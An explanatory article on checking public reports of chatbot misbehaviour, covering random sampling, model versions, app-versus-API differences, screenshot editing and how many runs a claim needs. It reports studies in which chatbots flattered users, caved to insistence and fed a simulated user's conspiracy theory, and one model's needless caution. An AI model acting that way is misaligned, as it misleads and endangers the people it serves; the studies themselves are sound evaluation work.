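# Checking user reports of AI misbehaviour on public chat and demo platforms: random variation, model size and version changes

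## User reports and controlled evaluations

A user report is a publicly shared observation of how an AI model behaved, usually a screenshot, a chat link or a pasted transcript. People post them on social media and forums when a chatbot answers wrongly, strangely or harmfully, and readers often type the same words into the same chatbot to check. They may well get a different answer even if the report is genuine, because chatbots generate text partly at random, one product name can cover several models of different sizes, and companies sometimes replace a model without changing the product name.

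A harmless example is a question that spread across social media in February 2026. A person who wants to wash their car asks a chatbot whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that all four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking. IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge* describes sceptics who took such answers as confirmation that AI is not very intelligent.

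Other people could ask a chatbot the same question and get "drive". For *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich asked each model once and then ten more times, through Opper's gateway, which gives developers access to many models. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, answered "drive" in seven of the ten repeats and "walk" in three. If its true rate of wrong answers is 30%, two people who each ask once have a 42% chance (2 × 0.7 × 0.3) of getting opposite answers, and could post conflicting screenshots that are both genuine.

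### How a chatbot produces a response

A language model is a large set of numbers, called weights, and a procedure for applying them to text. The text goes in as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next, based on the tokens so far. The software around the model then picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the response is complete.

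A model usually picks the next token by sampling, a random draw in which each token's chance of being picked equals its probability. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw, and at zero the model always picks the most likely token. Each drawn token becomes part of the input for the next step, so an early draw can affect everything after it. In Wunderlich's test, GPT-5's correct responses relied on the fact that the car had to be at the car wash, while its wrong ones focused on fuel efficiency.

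How often the answer varies depends on how unequal the probabilities of the possible answers are. Li and colleagues measured this directly on seven open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. At the point where each model had to give its final answer, they subtracted the log probability of "drive" from the log probability of "walk". Six models averaged between +2.2 and +13.8 on the car wash question. A score of +2.2 means odds of about nine to one for walking, so the model will occasionally answer "drive". At +13.8 the odds are about a million to one, and someone who asks a few times will almost certainly see only "walk".

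Wunderlich's counts have the spread one would expect from this. Of the 53 models, 33 never gave the right answer in ten tries, five always did, and 15 sometimes did. A single try could make a model look better or worse than it did over ten. Sonar, a model from the search company Perplexity, was right on the first test but wrong in all ten repeats. GLM-4.7, from the Chinese developer Zhipu, was wrong on the first test but right in six of the ten repeats. A run is one submission of a prompt in a fresh conversation, together with the response. The failure rate is the share of runs in which the reported behaviour occurs.

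### Models, snapshots and served systems

In everyday use, "model" can mean several things. A snapshot is one fixed version of a model's weights. A product name such as ChatGPT can refer to many snapshots over time, or to several at once. Users interact with the served system, which is the model plus everything the provider has put around it. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, say this system may include a system prompt (instructions that the provider places before the user's text, usually hidden from the user), filters, web search, adjustments based on the user's past chats and hidden reasoning steps. An outsider who sees only the final text cannot tell which part caused it. Michaelov and colleagues call this the credit assignment problem.

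The system prompt alone can determine whether a model answers the car wash question correctly. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, ran the question 20 times under each of six conditions on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from Anthropic. With no system prompt, the model was never right. An instruction to set out the situation, task, action and result before answering raised this to 85%, and a fuller prompt with details about the user and the car raised it to 100%. A follow-up on Sonnet 4.6, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), put the same instruction inside longer prompts of the sort a commercial product uses. The instruction on its own gave 20 right answers out of 20, but it gave only six inside one long prompt and none inside another. Both studies use only one question, so the percentages are weak evidence about reasoning in general, but the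 difference between no right answers and 20 out of 20 is far too large to be chance.

Developers can reach many hosted models without the chat product through an API, which lets one program send prompts to another. The address where a company serves a named model through its API is called an endpoint. Most formal testing uses APIs because a script can send thousands of prompts, whereas a chat app needs a person to enter them. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), an AI played a user with conspiratorial or delusional ideas in 56 conversations of 20 turns each. Half ran through the ChatGPT website, where research assistants pasted in every message by hand, and half through endpoints that OpenAI describes as matching the website's models. Graders then marked how strongly each reply showed behaviours such as flattery or reinforcing a delusion.

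GPT-4o scored nearly twice as high on the harmful behaviours through the API as on the website, where it referred the user to outside help 40 times as often. For GPT-5 the gap was smaller, but this time the website version was somewhat worse. The sample is small and the two human graders agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.52 on the main measure), though the pattern held whichever grader's marks the team used. Someone who checks a ChatGPT screenshot through the API may be testing a system that behaves quite differently, and no fixed correction can convert one result into the other.

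### Where people meet the models

In a developer's own chat app, users see little more than a product label. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, paying users who select "GPT-6" get GPT-6 Sol at most thinking levels and GPT-6 Astra at the Pro level. Users on the free plan get GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in its family. Users who reach a usage limit may continue on another model. The menu lets users choose how long the model thinks but shows neither a dated snapshot nor a temperature. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits* explains that the app can add reasoning automatically while the user has "Instant" selected, so the displayed thinking level is not always the one used. Many user reports omit even the product label. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), a review of public complaints about chatbots' stock phrases, found posts on the Chinese platform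 Weibo that did not specify a model.

An API playground is a web page where a person can type prompts to the API without writing code. The user picks a model by its technical name and can write the system prompt. Some names refer to a fixed version, while others are aliases that can be moved to a different one. OpenAI lists both the dated snapshot "gpt-4o-2024-08-06" and the alias "gpt-4o", which pointed to that snapshot according to a thread on its developer forum, *Where can I check the model alias updates?* The newer alias "gpt-5.6" points to "gpt-5.6-sol", and OpenAI lets developers set that family's reasoning effort (how much the model thinks before it answers) to one of six levels. Temperature has become harder to control. In the forum thread *GPT-5 models*, a user who requested a temperature of 0.2 posted the resulting error message, which showed that the model accepted only the default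 value of 1. According to another thread, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, OpenAI's reasoning models generally take no sampling settings, except for GPT-5.2 when its reasoning effort is "none".

Third-party hosts run open-weight models on their own computers. Users can usually choose the exact model and often the temperature, and some hosts, such as Hugging Face, also return token probabilities. Because the weights are public, anyone can in principle run the same version elsewhere. Michaelov and colleagues think this solves the problem of shifting versions, but caution that hardware, software and quantization (storing the weights at lower precision to cut costs) can still change the output. A host's page might not disclose these details.

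Side-by-side comparison sites send one prompt to several models and show the answers together. Some hide the models' names until the visitor has voted for an answer. Others, such as Opper's, show the names from the start. Visitors to Opper's site can put a question to dozens of models. In one session, Opper's *I want to wash my car*, the models cast 28 of 44 votes for walking. In another session with the same question, they cast 36 of 49 votes for it. The two totals cannot show that any model changed, because the sessions differed in the number of voting models and the wording of the options ("Walk" in one, "You should walk" in the other). Visitors to these sites typically learn a model's name but not its temperature or the host's other settings.

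Small hosted demos vary the most. A research group or hobbyist puts a model on a simple web page, and the model is often small or quantized because computing time costs money. Some builders provide a temperature slider and a link to the exact weights, while others provide only a text box and a model name. A demo can also disappear when its builder stops paying for the server, which removes the easiest way to reproduce what people saw there.

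### The two kinds of evidence compared

A controlled evaluation is a test with fixed prompts, a recorded model version and settings, a set number of runs and a scoring rule chosen beforehand. Li and colleagues built one, CORE-100, from the car wash question. It has 100 everyday scenarios with a hidden constraint of the same kind, each paired with a nearly identical version without the constraint. Five people judged every version, and a scenario qualified only if at least four agreed on the right action. The team finalized the scenarios before testing any model on them and preregistered the analysis, committing to it in advance.

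| | User report | Controlled evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Whatever the user typed, perhaps after earlier messages and under a hidden system prompt | Fixed wording; CORE-100 leaves the system prompt empty |
| Version | A product label, or nothing | A named model, ideally a dated snapshot, with the date of the test |
| Settings | The app's defaults, mostly out of sight | On record; temperature 0.7 in CORE-100 where the provider allows it |
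| Number of runs | Usually one | Set in advance; seven per prompt and model in CORE-100 |
| Choice of cases | The answer that struck someone as worth posting | A list fixed before the models answer |
| Scoring | The reader's impression | A rule; in CORE-100 a program reads off answer A or B |

Testing a model only on cases where a constraint applies can hide a bias towards caution. "Drive" is the right answer for someone who wants to wash a car, but a model that always recommends driving would also get it right. The paired case exposes such a model, because someone who only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash can walk. Li and colleagues therefore take the rate at which a model picks the cautious action when the constraint applies and subtract the rate when it is absent. A model that tracks the constraint perfectly scores 1, and one that ignores it scores 0. Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly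 in practically every run where the constraint applied, but it also took the needless precaution in 18% of runs where it did not, so it scored 0.82 and ranked fourth among ten models. An accurate screenshot of Opus answering "drive" to the car-washing question would not reveal this excess caution.

Each controlled evaluation measures one set-up, so its results may not hold for others. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, preferred "drive" on all six phrasings of the car wash question when Li and colleagues read off its probabilities, and it did so at every distance they tried. In Wunderlich's test, the same model said "drive" in one run out of ten. Distance is very unlikely to explain the difference. The two results are compatible because Wunderlich's test required the model to supply reasoning and Li and colleagues' did not. The host may also have run the model differently in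 the two tests.

User reports are better than controlled evaluations at revealing behaviour that no one thought to test. The car wash benchmark exists because someone posted a silly answer, and the audit by Kirgis and colleagues followed a wave of news stories in the summer of 2025 about users whom chatbots had encouraged in delusions. Some developers pay for certain kinds of report. In *Towards Trustworthy AI*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) studied such complaints in 4,438 Reddit posts and 48,797 comments about seven chatbots. Failures of basic reliability came up most often, but the secondary complaints differed by product, with privacy prominent for Gemini and security for Claude. The counts show what people talk about but cannot show how often a chatbot fails, because nobody knows how many uneventful conversations went unposted, and the team collected top-ranking posts, which favours striking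 ones.

One genuine report is enough for some purposes. Michaelov and colleagues class a single output as an existence proof, which shows that a system can behave in a certain way. If the behaviour is dangerous, that may be all a developer needs to know. Claims about how often the behaviour occurs, or whether one model is worse than another, require repeated runs on an identified system.

Anyone checking a disputed report therefore needs to establish whether the behaviour happened as shown or resulted from earlier messages or an edit, and how often it happens when other people send the same prompt. They also need to identify which system produced it, since the label on the screen may cover several, and whether that system still exists. A model can be withdrawn from the app but remain available through the API. OpenAI scheduled GPT-4.5 to leave ChatGPT on June 27, 2026 and the reasoning model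 o3 on August 26, with no change to the API. It also announced an August 10 shutdown for two API model names, "gpt-5.2-chat-latest" and "gpt-5.3-chat-latest". Once a model has been withdrawn, nobody can reproduce the reported behaviour unless the model was open-weight and somebody kept a copy, but the report may still be true.

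## What a screenshot or shared chat leaves out

Most user reports rest on a screenshot, which anyone can fake in minutes. In 2023, when bizarre replies from Microsoft's Bing Chat filled online forums, the technology site MakeUseOf printed a real ChatGPT conversation beside a doctored one. The writer estimated that faking one takes five minutes and basic Photoshop skills, and advised readers to look for mismatched fonts and misplaced buttons. Those checks don't help if someone uses the simpler method of editing the open page's text in a desktop browser. The new words appear in the site's own font, and a screenshot shows no trace of editing.

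Running the same query oneself can support a report but seldom refutes one. If a model fails on a query 10% of the time, nine in ten people who try it once will see nothing wrong, even if the screenshot is genuine.

### What each kind of evidence proves

Pasted text is as easy to fake as a screenshot, but it is more useful to a checker because it can include the whole exchange, and another person can resubmit the prompt with the same spelling and line breaks. A screenshot shows only one screenful, often without the start of the conversation. Pasted text still doesn't prove where the words came from, and the person who pastes it can remove a sentence without leaving a visible gap.

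A shared chat link opens a copy of the conversation on the provider's website, where the person who posts the link cannot rewrite the model's replies. The link is therefore good evidence that the product generated those words, but much weaker evidence of why. Many chat apps let users save custom instructions that are added to every conversation, and some keep a memory of facts from past chats, but a shared page may show neither. For example, a user could save the instruction "Agree with whatever I say about my health", ask whether to stop taking a prescribed medicine, and share a link in which the chatbot seems to approve without being told to. Users can also edit an earlier message or regenerate a reply until they like the result, and the shared copy may contain only the final version.

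Some providers let users export their chat history as a file. Depending on the product, the file may include the time of each message, an internal name for the model and discarded replies, which can show that a posted answer was the twentieth attempt. But the user can change the file in any text editor, and only the provider has the original to compare it with. An export is most convincing alongside a shared link to the same conversation.

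A complete API log records the model name, the system prompt, the settings, the full prompt, the response and the time. Providers commonly attach an identifier to each request, which lets their staff find the matching record for as long as the company keeps it. Outsiders cannot look up the identifier, so they still depend on the tester's honesty, but they can send an identical request. Even a complete log does not show which hardware or exact weights produced the response, and the chat app may behave differently from the API.

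### What a crop can hide

Earlier messages can affect a reply as much as the one visible in the screenshot. A Gemini user in *Towards Trustworthy AI*, a 2025 Reddit study by Li and colleagues, complained that the chatbot would eventually agree that eggs are a dairy product if the user kept insisting. A screenshot of the last reply would show a simple factual error, but the whole conversation would show that Gemini changed its answer because the user kept insisting, which is a different fault and needs a different remedy.

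Cropping can also change what a reply means. In Kirgis and colleagues' audit of delusional conversations, GPT-4o offered to write a fictional whistleblower memo about tampered vaccines "just as a thought experiment". It later wrote that the memo looked and read like a real internal leak. Seen alone, that message could pass for a claim that the leak was genuine. The full transcript shows that the memo was openly fictional, though it is still damning because the chatbot was feeding a user's conspiracy theory.

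When someone takes a screenshot during a conversation also matters. The human graders found that GPT-4o and GPT-5 referred the simulated user to outside help at similar rates in the ChatGPT app. But GPT-4o did so most around the fourth turn and less and less afterwards, while GPT-5's referrals increased towards the end of the 20 turns. GPT-4o would therefore look better than GPT-5 in screenshots from turn four and worse in screenshots from turn 20. Kirgis and colleagues ran every app conversation in a temporary chat so that one could not affect the next, but this meant they could not measure the effect of memory, which they suspect makes delusions worse.

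### How much public posts leave out

The review *Verbal tics in frontier language models* lists 28 posts and personal reviews from Reddit, X, Weibo and other sites, with a note on the main limitation of each. According to these notes, eight entries are missing prompts, outputs or test records. Seven entries concern a particular product but don't give its exact version. One of these is a magazine comparison that identifies OpenAI's system only as "ChatGPT-6". Two entries have both problems, and another two discuss AI writing in general without naming a model. In total, 15 of the 28 entries have at least one of these gaps.

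The real number is probably higher, because the register lists only the main limitation. Its note on a Reddit post praising Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, mentions that the poster had used the model for about two days. The body of the review adds that the poster had used unspecified prompts to prevent stock phrasing. The reviewers chose posts partly because they were readable and specified the model version, so ordinary complaints are likely to include even less of this information.

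The most complete entry is a GitHub issue about wordy answers from Claude models, which includes prompts, example outputs and scripts for repeating the comparison. But the runs mixed different effort settings, which could explain a difference in length between two models. Some other users give explanations that their evidence cannot support. For example, one Reddit user wrote that Google had secretly quantized Gemini 3.1. The reviewers discarded that claim and kept only the dated description of long-winded replies after the user had corrected a misunderstanding. This is a sensible way to read most user reports, since users can see a chatbot's replies but can't tell from them how the company changed the model.

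### Why striking posts say little about rates

Even a complete and genuine report gives little information about how often a behaviour occurs. Suppose a chatbot insults its user once in every million conversations. In 100 million conversations, this happens about 100 times. If half of the insulted users post a screenshot, the public sees about 50 posts and may conclude that the chatbot often insults users.

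Now suppose the same chatbot gets a date wrong in one conversation in a thousand. That makes 100,000 errors, but a wrong date is dull, and perhaps only one affected user in 2,000 posts it, so the result is again 50 posts. In general, the expected number of posts is N × p × s, where N is the number of conversations, p is the failure rate and s is the share of affected users who post. Readers see only the product, which is the same in both cases even though the failure rates differ by a factor of a thousand.

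Real chatbots have far more traffic than this. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) cites more than 900 million weekly users and billions of prompts a day for ChatGPT. A reply that occurs once in a million prompts would therefore appear thousands of times a day.

A single determined user can produce the same effect. If each run fails independently with probability p, the chance of seeing at least one failure in k runs is

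1 − (1 − p)^k

because (1 − p)^k is the chance that all k runs go well. With a failure rate of 1%, someone who tries once has a 1% chance of a failure to post. Ten tries raise this to about 10%, 100 tries to 63% and 300 tries to 95%. The resulting screenshot looks the same whether it took one try or 300. The formula assumes a fresh conversation each time. A user who keeps pressing in one conversation changes what the model has to respond to, so the chance may rise or fall from one attempt to the next. Users who reword the prompt after each success are also searching for a wording that fails, and the final wording may have a much higher failure rate than the question they began with.

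Counting posts doesn't help if many of them have the same origin. The verbal-tics review found a YouTube review that had reappeared on the Chinese video site Bilibili, and counted the two as one source. It also grouped several complaints about the model Grok 4.7 because they came from one discussion thread, where commenters had probably read the earlier comments.

Researchers can still learn from such material, as the 2025 Reddit study shows. Li and colleagues began with 28,058 posts and 348,231 comments from 51 Reddit forums, dated between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2025. They kept posts that mentioned one of seven chatbots, removed duplicates and dropped comments of ten words or fewer. They then used a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, to sort the complaints into seven risk categories from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The model chose the same category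 as the team for 87% of 200 hand-coded entries.

Wrong, inconsistent or otherwise unreliable output made up 58% of the reported risks. Accountability and transparency came next with 16%, followed by security and resilience with 9% and safety with 6%. Fairness, privacy and explainability together made up less than 10%. Li and colleagues suggest that people report what they notice in daily use. A user can spot an invented citation, but noticing unequal treatment requires comparing answers given to different people.

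Some category names can also mislead. Many of the security complaints about Claude concerned outages and other service disruptions, which have little to do with hacking. The study identifies the chatbot in each complaint only by name. The complaints about ChatGPT span two and a half years in which OpenAI replaced the underlying model several times, so the results cannot show whether one version was better or worse than another.

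### What a chat product adds to the model

When someone types a question into a chat app, the app also sends the model the system prompt, any custom instructions and perhaps notes from memory. Two people can therefore type the same words into the same app and give the model different inputs. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research which found that identical prompts got different responses in real users' ChatGPT and Gemini sessions than from a model with no user history.

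The date and the user's location are easy to overlook. A model's weights don't contain the current date, so many chat products insert it, and a search tool may use an approximate location. The answer to "When is the next election?" depends on both, so a checker in another country or in the following month may get a different answer that is just as correct.

When a model searches the web, its reply depends on what the search engine returns at that moment. A later search may find other pages, including news stories about the original screenshot. A screenshot of the answer alone also leaves out the searches, which can reveal odd behaviour. In 2025, for example, users noticed that Grok 4 was looking up Elon Musk's opinions before answering some contentious questions.

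Filters check the user's prompt, the model's reply or both. They can block a reply or replace it with a standard refusal, as the safety filter in the OLMo models' public demo does. Either way, the user sees a refusal. Someone who then runs the model without the filter may get a full answer and wrongly conclude that the original report was false.

The app also controls what is displayed. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026) compared health answers from ChatGPT with answers from the API. Every GPT-5.4 reply in the app began with a short preamble about how the model would approach the question, and none of the API replies had one. A researcher who counts words or looks for stock phrases would find a difference even if the answers after the preamble were identical.

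By default, an API request doesn't include the chat product's system prompt, memory or web search, so the model receives the same question in a different context. The developer can add some of the missing parts. *Challenges of Auditing* turned on web search and high reasoning effort for GPT-5.4 and turned both off for GPT-5.3 Instant, to match what the researchers had seen in the app, but left the system prompt empty. Outsiders can copy the settings they can observe, but they have to guess at the rest.

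### The dispute over the 2024 election tests

The difference between app and API became a public argument in February 2024. A month earlier, the AI Democracy Projects, a collaboration between the newsroom Proof News and a lab at the Institute for Advanced Study, had tested how five AI models answered voters' questions. In one example from Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, GPT-4 said a voter could wear a MAGA hat to the polls in Texas, although Texas is one of 21 states that forbid campaign clothing at polling places. Election officials and other experts judged half of the answers inaccurate, according to Proof News' *How We Tested Leading AI Models Performance on Election Queries*.

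The testers had accessed the models through APIs. Meta spokesman Daniel Roberts called the findings "meaningless" because they did not exactly mirror what a person would typically see in a chatbot (Fortune, 2024). Meta also said that the tested model, Llama 2, was meant for developers, while the public used a product called Meta AI (Proof News, *Leading AI Companies Fail to Address Problems With Inaccurate Election Information*).

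The objection was partly correct, because a test of Llama 2 through an API cannot establish the failure rate of Meta AI, which had its own instructions and filters. But "meaningless" was too strong, because developers build their own products on these models, and people who use those products may well receive the kind of answer that the testers saw. Roberts said such developers should read Meta's guide to responsible use, but he was not sure whether it mentioned elections. The objection also came with no evidence that Meta AI answered the same questions correctly.

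For *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises*, Proof News then put six questions each to the free consumer versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Meta AI and Gemini. Reporters checked whether the chatbots followed their makers' stated policies on sending voters to trustworthy websites, and found that ChatGPT and Claude fell short. The test could not give a failure rate for voters' questions in general, because it produced only 24 answers and used questions that had already gone wrong in the API test. It did show that the problem also occurred in the apps.

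Those models are now outdated, and more recent election tests have started with consumer products. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) examined the default consumer models of six developers, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Meta's Muse Spark. The researchers asked 15 ordinary voter questions, added five adversarial ones for each state, and checked whether the answers got worse in Spanish. States United's *AI and Elections* also tested the effect of the user's history. It used a free ChatGPT account and Google's AI in two set-ups, one in a private browsing session and one through an account with a history of visiting election-sceptic pages. In all three set-ups, the products directed voters to their state's official election website only some of the time.

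### Chat app and API in 2026

Between March and May 2026, Wang and colleagues carried out the most thorough comparison so far, testing seven systems from the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini product lines on nine benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). They sent each question to the chat website and to the closest matching API model within seconds of each other, so that an update between the two was unlikely to affect the result. The team ran every question five times on each side, in a fresh chat with memory and personalization turned off. They also turned off search and other tools in ChatGPT and Claude. Gemini had no such switch, so they instructed it not to search. They graded both sets of answers with the same procedure.

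The systems scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average through the API than through the chat app, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.2 to 5.6 points. All seven did better through the API overall, but the gap varied widely between benchmarks. The table shows the two largest gaps, one case with no difference and one in which the chat app did better.

| Benchmark | System | API score | Chat app score |
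|---|---|---|---|
| AITA (resisting flattery in advice on personal conflicts) | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.6% | 44.2% |
| WinoGrande (working out what an ambiguous word refers to) | GPT-5.4 Thinking | 94.0% | 75.0% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| BBQ (avoiding social stereotypes) | GPT-5.3 Instant | 91.5% | 93.9% |

The AITA result matters most for user reports, because flattery is a common complaint. The benchmark presents each personal conflict twice, once as the poster wrote it and once with the moral roles reversed. A model that sides with the poster both times is being flattering. Claude Haiku 4.5 did this in about 27% of cases through the API and 56% in the chat app, so someone using the API to check a screenshot of a flattering Haiku answer would be about half as likely to see the same fault. Comparisons between models can also be misleading if they are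 checked only through the API. On WinoGrande, Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat Haiku 4.5 by five points through the API but scored slightly below it in the chat app.

Other researchers have found larger differences on single questions. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026), they asked chatbots to score a pseudo-scientific claim. In February 2026, a Grok model gave it an average of 75 through the API, with very little variation. On the website, under the same model identifier, 13 of 15 runs returned 0 and the other two returned 40 and 42. One response gave 40 and then 0 as a second answer, so a screenshot cropped after the first number would have missed the change.

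The app can be more cautious than the API or less. In the same study, some models rated the claim higher on the website and others rated it higher through the API. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) gave personality questionnaires to seven models and found that the API versions scored lower on hostility and aggression than the app versions. Questionnaire scores are a poor guide to how a chatbot treats its users, but the result is another reason not to assume that the app, as a consumer product, will be milder.

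Wang and colleagues then tried to make the API behave like the app by adding system prompts that people had extracted from the chat products and circulated online. Across 45 pairs of system and benchmark, the average size of the accuracy gap barely changed, going from 6.5 points to 6.4. These figures are larger than the overall 3.4 because they ignore the direction of each gap, so gaps in opposite directions do not cancel out. Changing the temperature and a related sampling setting made no significant difference to accuracy either, in the four models and two benchmarks tested. Changing the reasoning effort had a significant effect in only one of eight comparisons.

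The circulated system prompts did reduce consistency. Two API runs of the same question agreed on whether the answer was right or wrong 97.2% of the time without a system prompt and 95.4% with one. In the chat apps the figure was 94.8%. Some of the extra variation that app users see may therefore come from the long system prompts. The accuracy gap remains unexplained. The circulated prompts may have been incomplete or out of date, the chat products may have used other servers, or the providers may have used different weights under the same model name. Wang and colleagues could not rule out the last possibility, because companies generally do not disclose which snapshot of a model their app uses.

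## Random sampling and the number of runs a claim needs

The same prompt can give different answers on repeated runs. How often this happens depends on the probabilities the model assigns to each token and on two settings that change them, temperature and top-p.

### Temperature and top-p

For every token that could come next, a language model first computes a score, which can be any number. The softmax formula then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If token i has the score z_i and the temperature is T, its probability is

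p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where exp(x) is the number e (about 2.718) to the power of x, and the sum covers all possible tokens.

Suppose there are only three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1 the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the first token has a probability of 7.39 / 11.11, or 0.67. A temperature of 0.5 doubles the scores before the exponentials are taken, and a temperature of 2 halves them.

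| Temperature | Token with score 2 | Token with score 1 | Token with score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

Halving the temperature squares the odds between any two tokens. Li and colleagues read off several models' probabilities for the answers to the car wash question. Among the models that gave "walk" the higher probability, the least one-sided had odds of about nine to one. At temperature 0.5 the odds would be about 81 to one, and someone who asked 20 times would probably never see "drive". At temperature 2 the odds would be about three to one, and about one answer in four would be "drive".

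Top-p removes unlikely tokens before the draw. The software ranks the tokens by probability, adds up the probabilities from the top until the total reaches the chosen value, and discards the remaining tokens. In the example from Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters*, tokens A, B and C have probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A top-p of 0.5 keeps A and B and excludes C. A related setting, top-k, keeps a fixed number of tokens.

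Top-p sampling can make a rare failure impossible to reproduce. In the three-token example at temperature 1, a top-p of 0.9 keeps the first two tokens, whose probabilities add up to 0.91, and drops the third. If the third token starts a harmful answer, a user without top-p will see that answer in 9% of runs, but a user with a top-p of 0.9 will never see it, however many times they repeat the prompt.

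Small chances of picking a less likely token also add up over a long response. If the most likely token has a 99% chance at each of 200 steps, the software will pick it every time in only 13% of responses (0.99^200). Two long responses to the same prompt therefore rarely match word for word, and a checker should compare the reported behaviour rather than the exact text.

### Which hosted models still offer these settings

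Chat apps rarely let users change the temperature, and developers who use APIs are now losing the option too. Anthropic's *Release Notes* for August 2025 state that Claude Opus 4.1 accepted either a temperature or a top-p value, but not both. Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, rejects any non-default value for temperature, top-p or top-k. Anthropic's *Migration guide* confirms this and applies the same rule to Opus 5. It also warns that temperature 0, which some developers had used to get repeatable answers, never guaranteed identical outputs.

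Google is also phasing out adjustable sampling settings. The *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommended leaving the temperature at its default of 1.0. When Gemini 3.5 Flash came out, developers in the forum thread *Was temperature and topP removal intentional?* asked why they could no longer adjust temperature and topP, and one replied that the API still accepted them. From Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite onwards, Google ignores all three settings, and it has announced that future generations will return an error if a request includes them. Google advises developers who want more consistent output to write explicit rules into the system instruction.

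Whether developers can set the temperature of an OpenAI model depends on the reasoning effort. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature and top-p from their requests unless the effort is "none". Two of the current models don't offer "none", so developers can't change their temperature.

| Model and host | Result of asking for a temperature of 0.2 |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 or Opus 5, Anthropic's API | Error message |
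| Claude Opus 4.7, OpenRouter | Normal response at the default temperature |
| GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, OpenAI's API | Unsupported at every reasoning effort |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI's API | Supported only if the reasoning effort is "none" |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash or Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Google's API | Normal response at the default temperature |
| Gemma 4 26B (open-weight), EmpirioLabs | Response at temperature 0.2 |

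The behaviour in the second row can mislead people who read user reports. OpenRouter is a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. According to its *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*, a request that sets the temperature for Opus 4.7 succeeds, but the setting has no effect. A user could therefore honestly report a result "at temperature 0.2" that came from the default temperature. The same could happen with Gemini 3.6 Flash.

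Hosts of open-weight models often still offer both settings, but their defaults differ. EmpirioLabs' *gemma 4 26b a4b* lists a default top-p of 0.95 for Google's Gemma 4. People who keep this default will miss responses that depend on the least likely tokens, which someone running the same weights at a top-p of 1 might see.

Fixed settings make reports easier to compare, since everyone who calls Opus 5 through Anthropic's API uses the same temperature. But OpenAI also tells developers in its guide to stop requesting token probabilities when the model reasons. Li and colleagues used these probabilities to see how close open-weight models were to giving the other answer. Without them, an outsider can only find this out by running the prompt many times and counting how often each answer appears.

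### How many runs it takes

The claim "this chatbot recommends walking to the car wash" is best treated as an estimate of a failure rate. A single run can show only that the rate is above zero, if the chatbot fails, or below 100%, if it answers well.

Suppose the true failure rate is 5%. The chance that ten runs all go well is then 0.95^10, or about 60%, so most people who run the prompt ten times will see nothing wrong. For a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once, a checker needs 0.95^n ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4, or 59 runs.

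| True failure rate | Chance that ten runs all go well | Runs needed for a 95% chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3% | 9 |
| 10% | 35% | 29 |
| 5% | 60% | 59 |
| 1% | 90% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 2,995 |

A checker who has seen no failures can still calculate an upper limit on the failure rate. The highest failure rate p that would produce n good runs at least 5% of the time satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 100 good runs, the failure rate is probably below 3%. After ten, the rule gives an upper limit of 30% (the exact figure is 26%), so ten good runs are compatible with a failure in one of every four conversations.

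When some runs fail and others don't, the Wilson interval gives a range of plausible rates. If the true rate is p, the observed share q in n runs will fall within 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) of p about 95% of the time. The interval contains every p for which the observed share is within that distance. Solving for p, with z = 1.96, gives the two ends:

(q + z²/2n ± z√(q(1 − q)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For seven correct answers in ten runs, q is 0.7 and the interval is 40% to 89%. For ten out of ten, it is 72% to 100%. The simpler formula in many textbooks, q ± z√(q(1 − q)/n), would give an interval of zero width at 100% for ten out of ten, even though ten runs still leave uncertainty.

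The width of these intervals matters for any rule with a cut-off. Some developers accept certain reports only if the behaviour occurs in at least half of attempts. If the true rate is 40%, a ten-run check will still show the behaviour in five or more runs 37% of the time.

Comparing two models takes many more runs than finding one failure. Suppose one model answers correctly in all ten of its runs and another in seven out of ten. If the 20 results were shuffled at random between the two models, all three wrong answers would land on the same model in 21% of shuffles, so the gap could easily be due to chance. To distinguish a 5% failure rate from a 10% one, a tester needs about 430 runs of each model for an 80% chance of a statistically significant difference at the usual 5% level.

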